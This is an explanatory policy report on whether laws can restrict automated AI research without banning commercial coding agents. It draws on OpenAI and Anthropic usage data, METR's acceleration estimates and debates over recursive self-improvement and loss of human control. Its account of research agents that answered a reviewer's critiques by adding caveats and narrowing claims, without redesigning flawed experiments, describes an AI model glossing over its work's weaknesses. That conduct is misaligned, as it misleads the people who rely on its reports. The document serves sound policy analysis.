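# Commercial coding agents and the problem of restricting automated AI research

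## Coding agents, automated AI research and the claim that they are one capability

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little or no human input between them. OpenAI sells Codex, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and Google sells Antigravity. Businesses use these products for routine software work, such as fixing bugs and adding features. All three sellers are also frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general AI models, and their staff use coding agents when building the next ones. This is a form of automated AI research, in which AI agents do the work of developing AI systems, from engineering and running experiments to choosing what to try next.

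Some people want governments to restrict automated AI research and leave ordinary commercial AI alone. One objection is that nobody could write such a rule, because the agent that repairs a shop's website is nearly the same system as the agent that repairs a training run. On this view, any restriction on AI research would also restrict commercial products.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A second, simpler program connects the model to a computer. When the model produces a request to open a file or run a command, the connecting program carries it out and returns the output to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or a person interrupts.

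Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives fixing a broken export button as an example of the tasks that new employees receive. A coding agent given this task searches the code for the button and finds the function behind it. It runs the function, gets an error message and traces the error to, say, a date format that another programmer changed the week before. It edits the function, writes a test that exports a sample file, and runs the new test along with the project's existing ones. If two of the old tests now fail because another page relied on the earlier format, the agent reads the error messages, revises its edit and runs all the tests again. Once they pass, it writes a summary of the change for a person to review. SWE-bench, a standard test of coding models, uses tasks of the same form. The model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its change must fix the bug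 and pass the project's tests.

People still make many of the decisions when they work with coding agents. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used an automated classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

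The loop is the same whatever the software is for. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations in which models learn. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and little else beyond some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected a person to take two to three days. Claude followed the same steps as in the export button example, this time to keep the development of AI models going.

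### How a company develops a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to list everything that such development involves. It modeled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks, which economists use to study automation. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers was too vague to help; its first task is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, grouped in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, applies the same six phases and briefly explains each. The examples below follow one imagined project, a new training recipe that has improved a small model.

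| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether the recipe deserves a test on a much larger model |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment to find out whether the recipe or some extra data caused the gain |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment and collecting the training examples |
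| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Watching the large training run, catching a fault and restoring the run to health |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Finding out why the new model scores poorly on one benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the results for the people who will choose the next project |

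Software engineering makes up the Build phase and much of Run. Deciding and parts of design and analysis call for research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic divides its own work in the same way, counting code, infrastructure and the supervision of training as engineering, and the choice and interpretation of experiments as research. OpenAI notes that a failure at one step can constrain the whole loop, and that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

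Epoch AI built its list from earlier literature and brainstorming, calls it a first attempt, and did not write it for regulators. The Run phase includes keeping "production serving" stable, which means keeping inference (running a finished model to produce output) reliable for paying customers. A statute that used the six phases as its definition of AI research would therefore also cover operating the commercial service.

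### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each task in this work on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

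Researchers define automated AI research broadly enough to include minor uses of AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from systems that suggest hypotheses to whole teams of artificial researchers. Both definitions are suitable for measuring a trend, but a law that used either one would cover a researcher who asks a chatbot to debug a script.

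At the far end of the scale is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own more capable successor, which then does the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that does this fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some other companies apply the term whenever AI contributes anything to improving a model. The definition matters to legislators because a ban on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense would stop nothing that companies do today, while a ban in the loose sense would stop work at all of them.

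Toner and colleagues describe the two worries behind singling out this use of AI. The first is that as agents do more of the research, people will understand and control less of it, because they will have more to review and less time to review it. The second is that faster research would give companies, governments and the public less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. In the most extreme scenario, each better model improves the next one faster, so the gains compound. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but most accepted that it is possible and worth preparing for.

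Many people inside the companies share the concern. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted it the next day with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI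 development".

This is a request for tools to impose restrictions, and it leaves open whether or when to use them. It also doesn't specify exactly what the tools would slow down, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out in its reply to the letter.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel (2026), the institute's director of policy, urged this in *We must pressure AI companies*, a September 28 response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models, and credited the demand to the United Nations human rights chief. The statement targets a use of AI rather than a class of models. It does not define recursive self-improvement, so a government that wanted to act on it would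 first have to choose between the strict and loose senses of the term.

### The objection in premises

Put in full, the objection to any such restriction has four premises.

1. Most of the work of AI research is software engineering.
2. A model that is good at ordinary software engineering is also good at the software engineering in AI research.
3. Frontier AI companies do their research with the agents they sell.
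4. To someone enforcing a rule, an agent's research work looks like ordinary coding.

The premises imply that a rule against the capability, such as a ban on models that can carry out AI research tasks, would also ban commercial coding agents. A rule against using the agents for AI research would leave them on sale, but the regulator would have to police activity that looks like ordinary coding. The second conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook because it concerns what an inspector can see rather than what a model can do.

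Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none of them has put the parts together. Chan and colleagues observe that Codex, Antigravity and Claude Code all focus on automating software engineering, which they call "a key component of AI R&D". That does not establish that software engineering is most of the work, and the best-known attempt to estimate its share is two years old. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI asked researchers about their working days. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to implement and debug experiments might automate half of their hours, though one participant cautioned that the effect could vary greatly between research tasks. Automating half the hours also need not produce half the progress, if the remaining hours include the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

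There is stronger evidence that skill at ordinary coding carries over to research code. IFP concludes that recent gains in software engineering appear to extend to the engineering that AI research requires. It bases this partly on a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. The company gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Because the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, the test measures how well a model executes research engineering but reveals little about its judgement. Skill also varies across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,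 reports that OpenAI's agents still fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

OpenAI says its researchers work with coding agents throughout the day, though Toner and colleagues found that company staff often get new models before the public does.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, so a kind of recursive self-improvement is already familiar. Toner and colleagues describe observers who similarly compare using AI tools in research to using modern programming languages instead of machine code. If they are right, ordinary programming did not become automated research at any particular moment, and legislators will struggle to draw a line between the two. But a gradual change can still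 be a large one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded in the same article that companies are now much closer to full autonomy than those earlier efforts were.

### Three meanings of "the same"

People who call a commercial coding agent and an automated AI researcher "the same" may mean that they are the same model, use the same skill, or perform the same activity. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each poses a different problem for a rule restricting automated AI research.

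The claim about the model is that one set of trained parameters serves both customers and the company's own researchers. This claim depends on the third premise, about company practice, and a company could make it false by training a separate model for research. Even where the claim is true, its force is limited, because a regulator could forbid the company to use the model on its own training code without taking the model away from customers, as a total ban would.

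A company that kept two models would still face the second premise, that the same skill lets a model repair a payroll system and write and debug training code. The first premise determines how much of AI research that skill covers. If both premises hold, any commercial agent above a certain quality is a research tool for anyone with the computing power to run experiments. This is a serious problem for a rule based on a capability threshold, because a model that passes the threshold for research will usually be one that businesses want to buy. A threshold might still work if it measured research judgement instead of coding, provided that automated research needs such judgement and commercial customers do not.

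The claim about activity concerns what the agent does from minute to minute, and depends on the fourth premise. It is the claim that, if true, would undermine a rule against use. Suppose a company sold an agent and promised never to let it work on AI research. The agent's model and skill would be unchanged, and compliance would depend entirely on whether an inspector could recognize the forbidden work. In the incident with the crashing training jobs, an inspector who saw only the agent's commands would have seen it testing environment settings one by one, as any systems administrator might. If the inspector could also have seen the tens of thousands of training jobs on the cluster, the purpose of the work would have been immediately clear.

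## Checking how far AI companies do research with the agents they sell

The objection assumes that frontier AI companies do their research with the same agents they sell. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their own work to check this for Codex and Claude Code. The products are the same, but staff often have newer models, access to private systems and far larger budgets. It is harder to establish how much the agents speed up research, because most of the evidence comes from the companies and much of it measures activity instead of results.

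### What customers buy and what staff use

Codex was on sale before it became OpenAI's main internal tool. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) tracks the change in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In August 2025, Codex accounted for under a tenth of the average employee's tokens, and ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, was still the default. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens that models produced inside the company each week. Use grew fastest in the research department, where median use in June was 56 times its November 2025 level. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters also switched to Codex around April 2026.

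Claude Code has a similar history at Anthropic. Before the company launched it as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic has also analyzed Claude Code sessions in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as repeated crashes in a training run or a model's low benchmark score. Many people outside the company use the same product for ordinary software. Anthropic's study of who makes the decisions in a session drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

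Customers give the agents long tasks as well. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model produced these estimates from a random 0.1% of users, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than exact.

Staff do have some advantages over customers, including earlier access to new models. Anthropic's chart of success rates in Claude Code sessions lists Claude Mythos Preview twice, the first time with the label "internal access", so staff were evidently running the commercial tool with a model that customers could not yet use. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink names early access to models and large inference budgets as the two things that could widen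 a frontier company's lead.

Staff can also connect the agent to private systems. OpenAI's employees report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Anthropic's engineers can also give Claude access to a training cluster, as one did in the case of the crashing jobs.

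Spending per person varies widely. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges developers who pay by use. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Udinmwen put the top researchers at up to $23,000 a day in November, and *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes growth that would soon make any of these figures out of date. The figures are based on customer prices, so they can't be used to tell what the computing costs OpenAI. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), estimates that the companies put roughly 10,000 times as much computing power behind their agents as members of the public do.

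A rule that banned "research agents" as a type of product would therefore cover little, since OpenAI's researchers and its lawyers use the same agent. Internal deployment sets the researchers apart. The term means a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it also sells the model. A regulator could ask a company which model its staff run, what systems they connect it to and how much they spend. Any difference between the staff's model and the one on sale is the least durable of these distinctions, because it disappears whenever the company releases the newer model.

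### What OpenAI counted in September

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result itself, and that the company's evidence was mostly about spending and volume.

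In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the figure that drew the most attention. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran, including subagents started by other agents, and converted the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives this as 24.8 hours of agent runtime, spread over agents working in parallel, for each eight-hour human day. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

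An hour that an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to this ratio as an hour in which it fixes a serious bug, so 3.1 agent-workdays do not amount to three extra days of research. OpenAI also applies the word "researcher" to everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, thought the data showed OpenAI taking up coding agents in 2026 like almost everyone else. OpenAI invites the comparison by citing the 3.1 figure as an example from its own team in an essay on what businesses can do with its agents.

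OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown markedly, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the view that people choose the direction and agents do much of the engineering. But a count of tokens will always make planning look small, because the decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines.

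OpenAI's sorting also suggests that a company can classify its agents' work by research phase from records it already keeps, which could help with enforcement. But OpenAI examined only its research organization, where it could presume that the work was research. An inspector would have the harder job of separating research from ordinary software work across a whole company.

Other measures in the September report are closer to research itself. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, despite new restrictions that summer on some training. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which allows more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures of activity.

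OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with verifiable outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

### Where agents succeed without help

OpenAI published a follow-up on November 18 that estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

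The two reports measure different things, so these rates can differ from September's without contradicting them. For example, if agents succeed at 70 of 100 long tasks and people intervene in half of those successes, the unaided success rate is 35%.

Both reports also cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over to agents. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and do those themselves. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, the rate understates the improvement. OpenAI says its researchers are delegating more complex tasks, so the second effect is probably present, but nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

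The most useful result for judging the objection is that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code. Training runs are part of AI development by any definition, so the agents did better at one part of AI research than at core engineering work for a commercial service.

This is evidence against one part of the objection, the claim that skill at ordinary software carries over evenly to research. An agent that succeeds three times as often at one job as at another has no single level of coding skill, and a good score on business software may be a poor guide to any particular research task. Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the jobs are, since a training run that goes smoothly requires little work from whoever is monitoring it.

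The same result also makes a restriction harder to write. OpenAI's figures don't show that agents master commercial engineering before they become useful for research, so they give a regulator no basis for setting a capability threshold between the two. A threshold based on reliable work on serving code would miss agents that can already supervise training runs. A threshold based on monitoring long computations would probably include agents that businesses buy to watch their own servers, because much of the work, such as reading logs, noticing faults and restarting jobs, is the same.

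### What Anthropic's code figures measure

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after it filed to go public.

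Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, but engineers directed and reviewed the work. An engineer who decides what to build, rejects two attempts and accepts the third may have made all the important choices without writing any of the code. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic relies on Claude for software engineering, but it does not show what share of the company's research Claude does.

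Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as one written before 2025, all of Kwa's models predict that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about conciseness matters a great deal because an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same function doubles the line count without adding to the research.

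Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, interprets the claim literally to mean that AI helped the company as much as making its staff four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

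People may answer such questions with their fastest tasks in mind. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey of how people use AI at work reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, and has tentative reasons to doubt even the smaller figures. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited METR's previous research on how badly people estimate such gains.

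Any law that used the same numbers would have the same problems. If restrictions began once AI wrote 90% of a company's code, the company could stay below the limit by changing what it counts as AI-written. Another company might be well above the limit and still leave every research decision to people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted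 access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic invited METR to do the work. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work.

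METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
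|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

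The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models show a change in the rate of progress, whereas someone who looked only at public models could defend the view that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. In a separate series, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tests only products on sale. A regulator that did the same might notice an acceleration some months after the company did.

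METR is much less sure about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. By simple arithmetic, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025.

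Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. Progress requires experiment compute, the computing power used to train and test models in the course of research, as opposed to serving customers. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas and more code, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power to test it all. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

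software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

In this model, progress is about 1.46 times as fast if only research labor doubles, and twice as fast if experiment compute doubles too. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. If Anthropic bought more computing power because its agents had made researchers more productive, that purchase is an indirect effect of AI, and METR's larger share could be right if such effects are included. A legislator needs to know what would happen if a company lost its agents but kept its computing power. On Tadepalli's account, research would slow by less than METR's 80% suggests, and Tadepalli concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger.

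There is also a dispute about whether benchmark scores measure the right thing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that these tests favor questions whose answers a program can check. Developers now train models on the same kind of question, rewarding answers that pass the check. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains in coding and mathematics are real, but sees no reason to assume equal gains in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

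METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore evidence that AI speeds up research that people still run. But Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

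Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

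Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the private version of a document can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private one that METR read. The private report gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

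METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If a law took effect when AI doubled the speed of a company's research, the August estimate of 1.97 would have put Anthropic just below the threshold, based on data that the public could not see. METR's later analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so Anthropic could fall on either side of the threshold depending on the method. Such a law would have to specify the method in advance and give the regulator the unredacted data.

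## Checking what AI research needs beyond coding

A company can use the same agent for AI research and ordinary software even if it is much better at one. If models that wrote excellent commercial software did poor AI research, a legislator could set a capability threshold between the two, and businesses would keep their coding agents. In 2026, evaluators found that the best models did well at both when someone else had set the goal and a program could check the result, but much worse when they had to decide for themselves what was worth trying. That gap doesn't separate commercial software from AI research.

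### Tests with checkable answers

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times the successful attempts. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

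The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and requires no knowledge of an existing project, and a program can grade the result. Because a single time horizon covers both ordinary and research engineering, it can't show whether a model is better at one than the other. The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of grading it automatically.

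By May 2026 these tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones for their November update on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year.

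These longer horizons are also less certain. METR had timed people on most of the old tasks, but its human times for the new set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but would barely change the doubling time. At the current rate of growth, horizons increase by that factor in about four months, so a model might cross a legal threshold of one working week about four months before or after its measured horizon does.

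Time horizons on real work are far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

METR's new set also includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them. This is realistic AI research because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what result would count as evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the models' evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

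Faisal gives the same result but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago it rated every model clearly below. That rating is hard to reconcile exactly with the result, since a design above the bar would presumably be of some use. Both place the best models close to the minimum METR would accept on work that can't be checked automatically. METR acknowledges it has too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

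### A research assignment with a $3,000 budget

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on entire research questions. Most earlier tests gave agents a predefined measure to improve, such as the speed of a program. A few developers instead sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, but acceptance is weak evidence of research quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

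The team took its questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had worked on those papers, and so had spent months on the same problems, graded the agents' attempts. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that analyzes tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web.

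The agents handled all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People had to patch one bug in the program that connected the model to its tools, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. In a survey the team ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of such errors.

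The research itself was poor, and the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

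A second AI agent reviewed the drafts throughout. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the graders later found. The research agents needed to redesign their experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They had plenty of money left for a redesign. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235.

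To check whether the open-source program around Claude had caused the problems, the team repeated the second assignment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. This agent improved on the first attempt by using real data instead of mostly artificial data. But it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one at a proper scale.

The same group had used a similar setup, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without human help. An agent can therefore deliver a commercial product and still fail at a research question, even when it does all the engineering the question requires. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that coding and AI research are one skill, though it comes from only one app and two papers.

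The study has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent, and Kirgis and colleagues say this could have affected the design and interpretation. These problems make the exact scores less reliable, but they don't explain why the agents ignored their own reviewer or stopped with most of the money unspent. The results also apply only to models from mid-2026, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

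An evaluator could adapt this method to measure judgement separately. One agent would receive only the research question, and a second would also receive the original authors' experimental plan. If the second did far better, the weakness would lie in choosing experiments, not in running them. But each test needs an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of expert grading, so a regulator could run only a few on each new model.

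### Three experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested Claude on three kinds of research work, which leave progressively more for the model to decide.

The test on training code requires the least beyond coding, because Claude only has to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. Claude's average speedup on this test rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold within a year. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training has not become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

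In the second experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers, then scored each method by the percentage of that gap it recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings with one another and recovered 97%.

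The agents needed 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth of the agents' time. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products. Unlike the agents with the $3,000 budget, these agents could see from the score after each experiment whether they were closer to the goal, so they needed less judgement to decide whether to continue.

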